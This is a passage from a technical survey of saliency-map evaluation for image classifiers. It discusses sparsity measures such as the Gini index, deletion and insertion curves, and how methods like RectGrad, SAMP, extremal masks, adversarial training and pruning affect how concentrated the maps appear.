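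Magnitude Aligned Scoring compares whole curves instead of single steps. Walker, Simon and colleagues, in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (2024), start from the observation that adding a constant to every score leaves the usual insertion and deletion results unchanged, although it turns a clean map into one with a uniform haze. For deletion, their score is the area under the model's curve plus a penalty, the area between that curve and the curve of remaining attribution. If *M*ₖ is the model's score after *k* steps, rescaled to run from 1 to 0 without rising, the quantity they average over the steps is

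$$M_k + |M_k - R_k|$$

A lower result is better. For insertion, they subtract the corresponding penalty, and a higher result is better.

The table applies both measures to the five versions of the ten-region map, with the same additive model.

| Version of the map | Gini index | Deletion correlation | Magnitude Aligned Score (deletion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Softmax, coefficient 1 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
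| Softmax, coefficient 5 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| Softmax, coefficient 20 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Ranks | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

Both measures are best for the original map, but the deletion correlation is only slightly worse for the map with a coefficient of 1, which is almost uniform. For small numbers, *e* to the power *s* is close to 1 + *s*, so this softmax mostly adds the same constant to every score. A correlation ignores that constant, but Magnitude Aligned Scoring detects it. A map can therefore have a deletion correlation close to 1 and still fail the definition of calibration that inspired the measure.

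It has its own weakness. Wherever the map is more diffuse than the model's response, *R*ₖ is larger than *M*ₖ, so the model's score cancels out and the expression reduces to *R*ₖ, which depends only on the map. The same happens with insertion.

Walker and colleagues illustrate their method with a photograph of a warplane, comparing a variant of Integrated Gradients with guided backpropagation, a gradient method that suppresses negative gradients. The ordinary insertion areas were 0.992 for the first map and 0.975 for the second. Subtracting penalties of 0.183 and 0.067 reversed the ranking, with final scores of 0.809 and 0.908. An insertion area of 0.992 means that the model recovered its full score almost immediately, so the attribution curve must lie below the model's curve nearly everywhere. The final scores are then essentially the areas under the maps' own cumulative curves, which equal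 (1 + *G*)/2, where *G* is the Gini index. The scores correspond to Gini indices of about 0.62 and 0.82, so guided backpropagation scored higher because its map was sparser.

That judgment may be right for a noisy map, but it is not evidence about the model. A map of sharp edges can be very sparse, and Kolek and colleagues remark that on one photograph guided backpropagation seemed to work more like an edge detector, highlighting even the floor tiles.

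The same cancellation may explain part of the consistency that Walker and colleagues report. They ranked three maps for each of 5,000 images and measured how well the rankings agreed from image to image, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For deletion on ResNet101 and ImageNet photographs, agreement rose from 0.38 with the ordinary score to 0.68 with theirs. But they chose three methods whose maps look very different, and some are noisier than others in most photographs. A score that mainly measures noise would rank them consistently whether or not the maps were faithful.

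The two measures also treat ties differently. In the 100-cell example, if the eight non-zero scores are roughly equal, the deletion correlation is 0.58 under every tie rule. The drops from the 92 tied cells are all paired with a score of zero, so their order doesn't matter as long as the model is additive. Under Magnitude Aligned Scoring, *R*ₖ is zero throughout the tail and the expression becomes 2*M*ₖ, which counts the arbitrary part of the curve twice.

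### Maps that rank and maps that select

Ties result from a broader mismatch between deletion curves and some attribution methods. A deletion curve needs a complete ranking of the features. Some methods provide one, but others select a set of features that is enough for the prediction and leave the rest unordered. Møller and colleagues place RISE, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients in the first group, and methods that optimise a mask of fixed area in the second.

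A selected set of features can be tested at a single point instead of along a curve. Kolek and colleagues show the classifier only what the mask keeps, then divide the share of the original class probability that remains by the share of the image's information that the mask retains. One of their measures of information is the entropy of the image's components. The test doesn't require ranking the features, so ties cannot affect it.

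The alternative is to train a method to rank everything. Møller and colleagues do this with Ra-NEM, which optimises the area under the insertion curve directly. The area is an average over all possible numbers of visible pixels, so it equals the expected score when *k* is drawn at random:

$$\text{insertion AUC} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f(x_{\text{top }k}) = \mathbb{E}_k\!\left[f(x_{\text{top }k})\right]$$

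Here *d* is the number of pixels, and *x* with the subscript "top *k*" is the picture with only the *k* highest-ranked pixels visible. A small network scores every pixel of a picture. The training procedure draws a random *k*, keeps the top *k* pixels, replaces the others with black, blur or noise, and passes the result to the classifier, which stays fixed. It then adjusts the small network to raise the probability of the original class. Because *k* ranges from one pixel to the whole picture, every position in the ranking affects the result for some *k*.

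Sorting has no useful gradient, so Ra-NEM adds random noise to the scores before it selects the top *k*, and uses a smooth approximation of the cut-off to calculate the adjustment. Drawing several values of *k* per photograph slows training but improves faithfulness, which is the insertion AUC minus the deletion AUC. On ResNet50, faithfulness rose from 0.520 with one draw to 0.607 with six, the number used in the main experiments, and to 0.617 with eight.

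The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers. An earlier method, NEMt, is a useful comparison because it trains a network of the same design and size to select a set of features.

| Classifier | Ra-NEM (ranks) | NEMt (selects) | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.607 | 0.505 | 0.568 (RISE) |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.440 | 0.332 (Integrated Gradients) |
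| ViT | 0.506 | 0.443 | 0.456 (Integrated Gradients) |
| VGG16 | 0.395 | 0.304 | 0.532 (RISE) |

Ra-NEM scored higher than NEMt on all four classifiers, although the difference on VGG16 was not significant at the paper's threshold. We would expect this if selecting methods have worse curves because they leave their features unordered. But Ra-NEM was also trained on almost the same quantity that the test measures, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of ranking from the effect of training. Møller and colleagues warn that the two kinds of method solve different problems. Training on the metric also does not guarantee the best result, since Ra-NEM came only fifth on VGG16. They suggest that it placed fifth because it predicts a ranking in one pass, whereas most of its competitors query the classifier about each new photograph.

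*Learn to Rank* takes a similar approach but optimises deletion as well as insertion. It treats the map as a permutation, or ranking, of the regions. During training, a region can be split between ranks, for example 70% third and 30% fourth. This makes the occlusion masks partly transparent, so the ranking can be optimised using gradients.

A single ranking can be best for every *k* only if the best set of *k* features is always contained in the best set of *k* + 1. Interactions between features can break this condition. Suppose region A alone gives a class score of 0.5, B and C give 0.1 each, B and C together give 0.9, and any pair that includes A gives 0.6. The best single region is A, but the best pair is B and C, so no ranking gives the best set at both sizes. Møller and colleagues concede that the condition is unrealistic for many models, but add that anyone who explains a prediction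 with a single map implicitly assumes it, because the alternative is a different map for each *k*.

Ra-NEM's scores are also meaningful only as a ranking. During training, the gap between two pixels' scores determines how often the noise swaps their order. A gap of 3 keeps them in order about 95% of the time. The gap does not measure how much more one pixel contributes than the other. So even when a Ra-NEM map has an excellent deletion curve, neither its Gini index nor the attribution left after covering its top regions can show how concentrated the model's evidence is.

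## How explanation methods make maps sparse

A map may be sparse because the model depends on few places, and training or pruning can produce such a model. But many explanation methods also contain steps that concentrate the scores for almost any model. The simplest of these steps sets scores to exactly zero. If a fraction *f* of a map's entries are non-zero, and those entries have a Gini index of *g* among themselves, the whole map has

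$$G = 1 - f\,(1-g)$$

A method that sets 90% of the pixel scores to zero produces a map with a Gini index of at least 0.90, even if the other 10% are all equal.

### Gradients that vary from pixel to pixel

Many maps start from the gradient of the class score, which varies sharply between neighbouring pixels. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, measured this variation in maps of 1,000 images and found much more of it in gradient methods than in perturbation methods such as RISE. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves more generally that taking a gradient amplifies fine detail and perturbing the input suppresses it.

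Much of the variation comes from the layers that shrink the network's grids. Max-pooling, for example, keeps only the highest of several neighbouring values, often four. In the backward pass, the position of that value gets the whole gradient and the others get zero. Muzellec and colleagues found a jump in fine variation at the pooling steps of ResNet50. An untrained copy of the network behaved similarly, so the pattern does not depend on what the network learned. They also found that a gradient without its finest variation predicted the effect of small input changes almost as well as the original gradient.

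Convolutions that move two positions at a time have a similar effect. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) notes that ResNet34 and ResNet50 contain such convolutions with filters one position wide. These filters read only a quarter of the positions in their input grid, so only that quarter receives gradient through them. By the formula above, this gradient has a Gini index of at least 0.75, although other layers and connections spread it out before it reaches the image.

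*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a uniform image. A 2 × 2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1 moves across the image in steps of two. The gradient of the summed output is 1 at three of every four pixels and −1 at the fourth, so the map shows a regular grid that isn't in the image. The map's absolute values are all equal, which gives a Gini index of 0. Setting the negative scores to zero instead gives an index of 0.25.

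Random noise can also look fairly sparse. If every pixel's gradient were an independent draw from a normal distribution centred on zero, the absolute values would have a Gini index of 0.41, and the top tenth of the pixels would hold 26% of the attribution. Summing the absolute values over regions of 400 pixels would reduce the index to about 0.02. Occluding the top-scoring pixels can therefore remove much of a noisy gradient map's attribution, while occluding the top-scoring regions removes very little more than it would from an even map.

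### Multiplication by the difference from a reference input

Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from a reference input, so a pixel that equals the reference gets zero attribution, however steep its gradient is. This would matter for the black sheep that a network misclassified as a cow, because with a black reference, the darker the sheep's wool, the less attribution the method could give it.

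The map is still complete, but it cannot show whether the blackness was evidence. The picture alone also gives it a high Gini index. Bin Zaqy and Bent's plant photographs were about 90% black, so any such map of them has an index of about 0.90 or more.

*GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) replaces the fixed reference with a realistic image of another class. A generative network, trained partly on feedback from the classifier, alters the picture just enough to change its class. The map then shows which pixels led the classifier to one class rather than the other. For example, to explain why a handwritten digit is a 0 and not a 6, the network removes the upper right of the 0 and closes the lower loop of the 6. Part of the evidence for the 0 is the absence of ink in pixels that are black in the picture and so do not differ from an all-black reference.

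They compared the Gini index of Integrated Gradients maps on three collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and objects (CIFAR-10).

| Images | All-zero reference | Nearest training image of the other class | Generated reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.909 | 0.911 | 0.919 |
| SVHN | 0.606 | 0.713 | 0.783 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.565 | 0.639 | 0.626 |

The all-zero reference never gave the sparsest maps, but on MNIST it came close. Shih and colleagues suspected that its sparseness benefited from "incorrectly hiding some key features". They give example maps as support, but no experiment that isolates the effect. Their suspicion is consistent with the makeup of the images. Only about a fifth of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit contain any ink, so a zero reference guarantees an index of roughly 0.8 regardless of the classifier.

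They also inverted the 100 highest-ranked pixels one by one and measured the average fall in the gap between the two class scores. On MNIST the fall was 0.614 with the zero reference and 1.421 with the generated one, although the two sets of maps were almost equally sparse, so the index is little help in predicting the deletion results here. The generated reference was designed to separate those two classes, so this test suits it and is weaker evidence about ordinary explanations of a single class.

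The same table lists a Gini index of only 0.047 for DeepLIFT, a relative of relevance propagation, on MNIST with the zero reference. DeepLIFT also gives zero to pixels that equal the reference, so the Gini index of its absolute scores should be about 0.8 or higher. The scores were probably rescaled or shifted before the index was computed, so the table's comparison between methods is unreliable.

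### Rectification and thresholds

Other methods discard weak or negative signals on purpose. RectGrad, which Kim, Koo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, does so at every layer. Most image classifiers contain rectifiers (ReLUs), units that output zero when their input is negative. An ordinary gradient passes backward through every unit with a positive output, including units that respond to irrelevant background. RectGrad lets it pass only where the unit's activation *a* multiplied by the gradient *R* arriving from above exceeds a threshold τ:

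$$R_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } a \cdot R > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold is a percentile *q* of these products, so the user sets in advance how many units to block in each layer. Finally, the method multiplies the result by the input pixels and sets negative values to zero. This is the same multiplication as in the previous section, with black as the implied reference.

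Kim and colleagues varied *q* for photographs of a cabbage butterfly. The maps hardly changed for *q* between 20 and 80, probably because most units were inactive and their products were already zero. Between 80 and 90, the maps showed the butterfly along with flowers or grass. Above 95, they showed mainly the spots on its wings. The network and the photographs stayed the same, but a reader who saw only the maps above 95 could easily conclude that the network recognises the butterfly by its spots alone.

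In an example from the same paper, a model adds up four contributions of 3, 20, −100 and 0. With *q* = 74, RectGrad passes the gradient only through the unit that contributes 20, which has 16% of the total absolute contribution. The threshold removes the much larger contribution of −100, which counts against the class. Kim and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a classifier picks the class with the highest score, so the important units are the ones that raise the score most. This is reasonable if the map is meant to show what supports the class. But if the −100 came from a region of the picture, covering that region would change the score far more than covering anything the map shows.

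There is good evidence that the threshold also removes real noise. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on small photographs whose top left corner they had overwritten with random values. The plain gradient gave the corner attribution even though it was useless for classification. One version of RectGrad gave it the least of all the methods they tested. They also thresholded the competing maps to a similar sparseness, replaced pixels in the training images and retrained the classifier. When they replaced the pixels that each map ranked lowest, RectGrad lost the least accuracy (0.338, measured as an area, against 0.393 for DeepLIFT and 0.444 for a random ranking). When they replaced the highest-ranked pixels, its lead was tiny (0.539 against 0.541 for the gradient multiplied by the input). RectGrad seems better at identifying unimportant pixels than at ranking the most important ones.

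Relevance propagation has a softer threshold. One common rule adds a small constant ε to the denominator when a neuron divides its relevance among its inputs. With ε = 0.1, a neuron whose inputs sum to 5 passes back 98% of its relevance, while one whose inputs sum to 0.1 passes back only half. Over many layers, weak signals fade and the total relevance decreases.

*EVO-LRP* (Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues, 2025) used an evolutionary search to tune such rules layer by layer. The search tried many settings on 64 ImageNet photographs and kept those that scored best on a chosen measure. For the same VGG16 network, average sparseness rose from 0.49 with the basic rule to 0.72 with a tuned ε rule. (The printed formula for sparseness can't give values below 1, so these are probably Gini indices.) Tuning another rule for sparseness produced maps that traced the outlines of objects in sharp positive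 and negative lines, while tuning it for faithfulness produced maps that covered broad regions. A viewer might conclude from the first maps that the network relies on edges, and from the second that it relies on whole objects.

Sometimes researchers remove the lower-scoring pixels only when they draw the map. *SSplain* (2025), which explains a classifier of eye disease in premature babies, displays the top 5% of pixels and colours the rest purple. It also enforces sparseness and smoothness directly, and the scores fall on the blood vessels of the retina. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses several cutoffs. For a photograph of a fish, relevance propagation marks the eye when the top 5% of pixels are kept and the whole fish when more are kept. Showing several cutoffs together, as that paper does, prevents readers from mistaking the pixels in one map for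 all the evidence.

### Masks with a fixed area

Extremal perturbations, the fixed-area masks of *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, make the size of the explanation an input. For an area *a*, such as 10% of the picture, the mask is

$$m_a = \underset{m:\ \text{area}(m)=a}{\arg\max}\ f(m \otimes x)$$

Here *m* ⊗ *x* is the picture with the region the mask selects left sharp and everything else blurred. The mask must be smooth because an unrestricted search tends to find odd, adversarial patterns. The optimisation sorts the mask's values and penalises any difference from a list with the required proportion of ones and zeros, so the finished mask is nearly binary.

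If we read such a mask as an attribution map, its Gini index is 1 − *a*, so a 5% mask has an index of 0.95 for every model and photograph. Covering the masked region also leaves no attribution for any model. The mask gives no information about weaker evidence outside it, or about whether another region of the same size would have worked almost as well.

The area limit has a strong argument in its favour, though. In the earlier method of Fong and Vedaldi, the model's score and the penalties on the mask have no common unit, so it is hard to know what a given balance between them means, and different weights produce different masks. With a fixed area, the question is clear: which tenth of this picture best preserves the score? Repeating the search for several areas gives another useful quantity, the smallest area that keeps the score at a chosen level:

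$$a^{*} = \min\{a : f(m_a \otimes x) \ge f_0\}$$

The smallest area needed to match the intact photograph's score is a finding about the model, unlike the sparseness of any single mask. The researchers tested areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% on VGG16. The smallest sufficient area was 10% for a garter snake, 20% for a vulture and 40% for a freight car. For a porcupine, about 15% of the picture was enough to score higher than the whole photograph, and blurring the best 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything.

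The first half of the porcupine result shows that a small region is enough to preserve the model's score, but only the second half shows that the score is low without that region. Both halves are needed because optimising a mask to preserve the score does not guarantee that the score will be low when the region is removed.

### Paths chosen for concentration

Integrated Gradients uses a straight-line path, but many other paths also give complete maps. *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* proposes choosing the path that concentrates attribution most, measured by the variance of the scores. For three features with the same total, this criterion ranks (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) above (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The first map has a Gini index of 0.40 and the second 0.07.

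Checking every path is impossible, so the method, called SAMP (Salient Manipulation Path), uses a greedy search. At each step it multiplies each pixel's gradient by the change still remaining for that pixel, then changes the pixels with the largest products. It repeats this until it has converted one picture entirely into the other. SAMP can insert pixels into a reference input or delete them from the photograph, and by default it does both and adds the results.

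In an additive model, each feature contributes the same amount no matter when it changes along the path, so every path gives the same map. To address the worry that SAMP would concentrate attribution blindly, the researchers test it on a model that counts blue pixels, and SAMP's map is consistent with the count. But a counting model is additive, so SAMP's choice of path could not have concentrated the attribution.

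Interactions provide that freedom. Suppose either of two features is enough for the full score:

$$f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$$

The score goes from 0 to 1 as both features go from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives each feature one half. A path that inserts *x*₁ first gives it 1 and gives *x*₂ 0, because the score is already at its maximum when *x*₂ changes. Both maps are complete, and the second is sparse only because of the path. If we occlude *x*₁ with zero, the second map has no attribution left, but the model's score is still 1.

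Running the path in the other direction can change the answer. If we delete *x*₁ first, the score does not move, and *x*₂ gets the whole drop when its turn comes. Adding the two directions then restores the even map, so SAMP's default is less extreme here than either of its halves. The effect of direction is also visible in the deletion and insertion results for 100 ImageNet photographs and one ResNet50 network:

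| Path | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting pixels only | 0.108 | 0.659 |
| Inserting pixels only | 0.199 | 1.330 |
| Both, added together | 0.159 | 1.056 |

Each direction does best on the test that resembles it. SAMP's improved version beat Integrated Gradients on both measures (0.145 against 0.197 for deletion, and 1.116 against 0.725 for insertion), so its rankings are clearly useful for these tests. But SAMP builds its map by nearly the same procedure as the test. Of the four combinations of reference inputs the researchers tried, the best also matched the test's fill values (black for deletion and blur for insertion). The scores are therefore weak evidence that the model's dependence is as concentrated as the map.

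### Coarse maps from small grids

Grad-CAM and RISE have the opposite limitation, because both enlarge small grids. Suppose only one cell of a 7 × 7 Grad-CAM grid is active. Ordinary smooth enlargement to 224 × 224 pixels turns that cell into a 64 × 64 patch, or 8% of the picture, even if the network used a detail ten pixels wide. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes that most existing methods produce such blobs, and that some critical tasks need finer detail.

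RISE also spreads attribution in another way, because its random masks often leave an irrelevant pixel visible together with a relevant one. For example, suppose a model scores 0.90 when one particular region out of ten is visible and 0 when that region is hidden. If the masks show each region half of the time, RISE gives that region 0.90 and each of the other nine 0.45. The Gini index is then 0.08, although the model depends on a single region. Min-max scaling removes the 0.45 that all ten regions share and raises the index to 0.90.

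A coarse map can still be sparse, because the grid limits only how narrow a peak can be. Eigen-CAM uses the strongest pattern shared by the last layer's feature maps as its map, but that pattern need not be evidence for the class. In the *NObSP* (2026) comparison, Eigen-CAM had the sparsest maps but the worst result on a test that deletes whole regions.

Coarse maps also have advantages. The pointing game checks whether the highest point of a map lies on the labelled object, and RISE passed it 87% of the time, against 76% for Integrated Gradients and 81% for SAMP's improved version. The SAMP researchers attribute this to RISE's blocks, which are not sensitive to single outlying pixels.

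### Readability and the forest example

People usually defend sparse maps as easier to read. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanations for object detectors, associates a high maximum-to-mean ratio with less information to take in and less ambiguity. This is plausible for a photograph with one object. Ease of reading can also be a good reason for a method to leave things out. A doctor with a minute to check a diagnosis may find three marked spots more useful than a faint haze over the whole scan.

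*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* shows two maps that explain one network's prediction for an aerial image filled almost entirely by forest. The occlusion map covers the forest almost evenly and has a Gini index of 0.08. The relevance propagation map concentrates on a small area and has an index of 0.47. The researchers find the even map easy to interpret and the sparse one misleading.

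The methods also differed on three collections of aerial and satellite images. Occlusion had the lowest average index of the five methods tested, between 0.31 and 0.50, and DeepLIFT had the highest, between 0.60 and 0.71. Within each collection, the two averages differed by 0.20 to 0.40, even though the network was the same.

Part of the gap comes from the size of the occluding window, which measured 50 × 50 pixels and moved in steps of ten pixels. Images in the collection with the forest were only 120 × 120 pixels. Each pixel's score is an average over all the windows that cover it. Even if the network depended on a single pixel at the centre, 56% of the map would be non-zero, and the map's Gini index would be only 0.57.

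The forest's index of 0.08 is far below that, so smoothing alone does not explain it. The score must have changed by similar amounts wherever the window was. But the index is the same whether each window lowered the score by 0.3 or by 0.003. In a farmland image from the same collection, a black rectangle over part of the fields raised the score from 0.90 to 0.99. An even occlusion map may therefore mean that the network uses the whole forest, or that covering any one patch barely changes the score.

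The relevance map may also be more accurate than it looks. The researchers judge it by where the forest is, but a network could recognise a forest from one patch of texture. They do identify a weakness of relevance propagation that could mislead here. The method distributes a fixed total, so a class that covers a large area gets a low score per pixel. In an image with farmland and a smaller built-up area, the two classes had similar outputs, but the scores reached only 0.02 for the farmland and 0.18 for the buildings. Low scores alone do not change the Gini index, but they make it possible for a few stray pixels to hold a large share of the total. Scaling the map to its maximum then makes the rest of the forest look empty.

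## When the model itself depends on few regions, and when it has spare evidence

A sparse map can be as ambiguous as the even occlusion map of the forest. A single bright region may be the only evidence the model uses, or one of several pieces of evidence that are each enough for the prediction. Which of these is true determines what happens to the score when we cover the region, and the original map usually doesn't show it.

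### Two models with two features

Suppose a picture can contain two features, *a* and *b*, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. Both are present, and the fill value and the reference input are both 0. One model outputs max(*a*, *b*), so either feature is enough for a score of 1. A second model outputs the product *ab*, so a score of 1 requires both.

Integrated Gradients moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), keeping the two features equal throughout. The gradient of a maximum has no unique value where its inputs tie, so the software needs a rule for choosing one. If the rule gives the whole gradient to the first input, *a* gets an attribution of 1 and *b* gets 0. Covering *a* then leaves no attribution in the old map. But the model's score is still 1 because *b* is present, and a recomputed map gives *b* all of the attribution.

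The product from earlier behaves in the opposite way. Covering *a* leaves half of the original attribution, but the score drops to 0 and the recomputed map is empty.

Both models have other complete maps. For the maximum, a rule that splits tied gradients equally gives each feature one half. For the product, a path that inserts *b* before *a* gives *a* all the credit, because the score rises only when *a* is inserted.

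| Model | Map for (*a*, *b*) | Left in the old map after covering *a* | Recomputed map | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(*a*, *b*) | (1, 0) | 0% | (0, 1) | 1 |
| max(*a*, *b*) | (½, ½) | 50% | (0, 1) | 1 |
| *ab* | (½, ½) | 50% | (0, 0) | 0 |
| *ab* | (1, 0) | 0% | (0, 0) | 0 |

The attribution left in the old map can be 0% or 50% whether the score stays at 1 or falls to 0. The recomputed map is more informative here because its total equals the new score, by completeness, and it shows where the remaining evidence is.

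Methods that lack completeness lose even this link. For example, a model that outputs the maximum of three features, *a*, *b* and *c*, each equal to 1 when present, still scores 1 after we cover *a*. If we then score *b* and *c* by covering each in turn, both get 0 because either can replace the other, so the recomputed map is empty.

The last row of the table also shows that a feature with zero attribution can be essential. The attribution of *b* is 0, but covering *b* would lower the score from 1 to 0. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that this problem is general for complete and linear methods. A method is linear if its map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Under a complete and linear method, two models can have the same attributions but respond in arbitrarily different ways when a feature changes.

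One number per feature is too few to distinguish these two models, but adding a number for each pair is enough. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, do this for models that rate how well a picture matches a caption. They approximate the score when only a set *S* of features is visible by

$$\hat f(S) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in S} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} e_{ij}$$

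For max(*a*, *b*), each feature gets 1 and the pair gets −1, which cancels the double counting. For *ab*, each feature gets 0 and the pair gets 1. A negative pair term therefore indicates spare evidence, and a positive one indicates joint evidence.

Adding *p* times a feature's pair terms to its own term gives its score in an ordinary map, where *p* is the probability that a feature stays visible in the random masks used to fit the explanation. With *p* = ½, the maximum and the product both get the map (½, ½). With *p* = 0.9, the maximum gets (0.1, 0.1) and the product gets (0.9, 0.9). Methods that hide only a few features at a time therefore give redundant features low scores.

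The drawback is the number of pairs, which is 25,425 for a model with 196 image patches and 30 pieces of text. One of the paper's shortcuts keeps only the pairs among the 72 highest-scoring inputs, which leaves 2,556.

### Redundancy and the order of removal

In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) study models trained on logical formulas built from AND and OR, for which they can list every set of inputs that determines the answer. Every explanation method they examined missed needed information in at least some scenarios. They distinguish a map that marks one minimal set of inputs from a map that marks every relevant input, and point out that a minimal map gets a less steep deletion curve because redundant evidence remains after the marked inputs are removed.

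Suppose max(*a*, *b*) also takes two irrelevant features, *c* and *d*. If a map gives *a* and *b* one half each, the deletion test removes them first, so the scores are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and the deletion AUC is 0.375. A map that gives everything to *a* leaves *b* tied with *c* and *d*, so the AUC is 0.375, 0.625 or 0.875, depending on whether the tie rule removes *b* second, third or fourth.

For this reason Schwenke and Atzmueller prefer to remove the lowest-scoring features first. In our example, the score then stays at 1 for both maps until the last feature is removed, and both have an area of 0.875. This order no longer penalises the minimal map, but it also doesn't reveal that the map left out *b*.

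### Detectors that lean on a few patches

A detector of AI-generated images should have plenty of spare evidence, because a generator that made the whole picture should leave traces in every patch. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *All Patches Matter, More Patches Better*, tested this by filling each image with copies of one randomly chosen patch. Detectors still reached 90% accuracy on pictures from one version of the generator Stable Diffusion.

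On ordinary pictures, however, masking a single patch reduced the detectors' accuracy by 18.7% on average. For one detector, UnivFD, the researchers also masked patches of different sizes and positions and measured recall, the share of generated images it identifies. Recall fell substantially, and much more for some positions than for others.

They then set each patch to zero, leaving the rest of the image unchanged, and measured the effect on the gap between the raw scores for "synthetic" and "real". A few patches had large effects and most had small ones. Because these maps come from direct interventions on the model, their sparseness is better evidence of concentrated dependence than sparseness in a gradient map would be.

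So a picture can contain redundant evidence that the model doesn't use when its main evidence is hidden. Yang and colleagues attribute this to lazy learning. In their account, once the easiest traces in a few patches have lowered the training error, training no longer pushes the detector to learn others. This is plausible, but the copying experiment shows that the detectors can use the evidence in a typical patch when it fills the image. Part of the drop may therefore come from the black patch itself, if a detector treats it as a sign of a real photograph.

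To fix this, they train the detector on real photographs in which a generator has reconstructed a random half of the patches, so the traces appear in unpredictable places. A second training objective makes the detector represent all generated patches similarly. The resulting detector spread its attention more evenly and averaged 97.2% accuracy over eight generators, compared with 88.8% for UnivFD, which uses the same kind of image encoder.

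### Adversarial training

Training can also make a model depend on fewer regions, either by design or as a side effect. Adversarial training makes a classifier robust by slightly altering each training picture in the way that harms the classifier most. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) showed why this can produce sparser maps, starting with one-layer models.

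Such a model multiplies each feature *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the results. Let the correct label *y* be 1 or −1, and let the adversary change every feature by at most ε. The most harmful change shifts each feature by the full ε in the direction that lowers the correct answer's score. A training step on the altered example then pushes *w*ᵢ by an amount proportional to

$$y\,x_i - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$$

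The average of *y* *x*ᵢ measures how strongly the feature is associated with the label. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two features have positive weights. A feature of strength 0.5 gets an average push of roughly 0.4, so its weight grows. A feature of strength 0.02 gets roughly −0.08, so its weight shrinks towards zero, whereas ordinary training would increase it. Integrated Gradients multiplies each weight by the feature's difference from the reference, so small weights give small attributions. In this case, a sparser map correctly describes a model that depends on fewer features.

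The theory covers only one-layer models, but Chalasani and colleagues found that adversarial training also gave sparser maps in deep networks trained on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, with little or no loss of accuracy. This held for both Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, another attribution method. They also compared adversarial training with an ordinary penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty made the maps almost as sparse in one-layer models, but in deep networks it increased sparsity much less at the same accuracy. Sparse weights therefore don't seem to explain the effect in deep networks. A less noisy gradient could contribute to it, as could the model depending on fewer regions.

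Later results are mixed. Suwal and colleagues trained classifiers on American and German traffic signs and compared the Gini index of the maps before and after adversarial training:

| Explanation method | American signs | German signs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | +0.01 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | −0.04 | +0.03 |

They suggest that the low resolution of the sign images may explain the difference from earlier work. A tenfold stronger adversary gave maps that looked sparser, but accuracy on the American signs fell from 97% to 93% and the measured index still did not rise. The changes in the index are small, and the paper's printed formula for it mishandles negative scores, so the direction of these changes is weak evidence.

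How sparse a map appears can also depend on the size of the regions measured. Bok and colleagues compared CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, with adversarially robust versions. When they merged the maps into coarser cells, the Gini index stayed fairly stable for ordinary CLIP but changed more for the robust versions. A claim that robust training makes maps sparser therefore needs to state the region size.

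### Pruning

Pruning removes weights that a network doesn't seem to need. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* applied it to a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes. The researchers removed the smallest weights, reset the others to their starting values, retrained the network and repeated the cycle. Accuracy was 84.2% for the full network and 84.0% with 70% of the weights removed.

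The Gini index of plain gradient maps rose until about 10% of the weights had been pruned, and that of Integrated Gradients maps until about 20%. Both then levelled off, although the paper's abstract describes heavy pruning as reducing sparseness. Background noise was visible again once half of the weights had been pruned.

The researchers also removed the highest-scoring pixels and filled the gaps from neighbouring pixels. For plain gradients, the accuracy loss was largest at 20% pruning. For Integrated Gradients, the loss hardly changed up to 20% pruning and was largest at 50–70%, where the maps looked noisier. By this test, the pruning level that produced the most faithful maps depended on the attribution method, and the most faithful Integrated Gradients maps were not the cleanest.

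On traffic signs, pruning after training changed the Gini index by no more than 0.01, while pruning before training lowered it by up to 0.25. Yet when Suwal and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels, accuracy usually fell faster in the pruned networks than in the original. They conclude that pruning makes the explanations more faithful.

Another possible reason is that a pruned network tolerates missing pixels less well, whichever pixels they are. Removing random pixels from both networks' inputs would separate the two explanations, because a fragile network would lose accuracy faster under random removal as well. We can also infer little about redundancy in the picture from a network's ability to lose most of its weights, since a network with very few weights could still recognise a dog from either its head or its paws.

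### One strawberry out of a basket

Pictures with several objects of the same class are natural examples of max(*a*, *b*). *What Pixels Are Enough?* introduces SEAMS, a method that searches for a small mask that preserves a chosen output, such as the class probability. SEAMS fills the area outside the mask with blurred and heavily distorted versions of the same picture, then adjusts the mask to keep the output close to its original value while penalising the mask's size.

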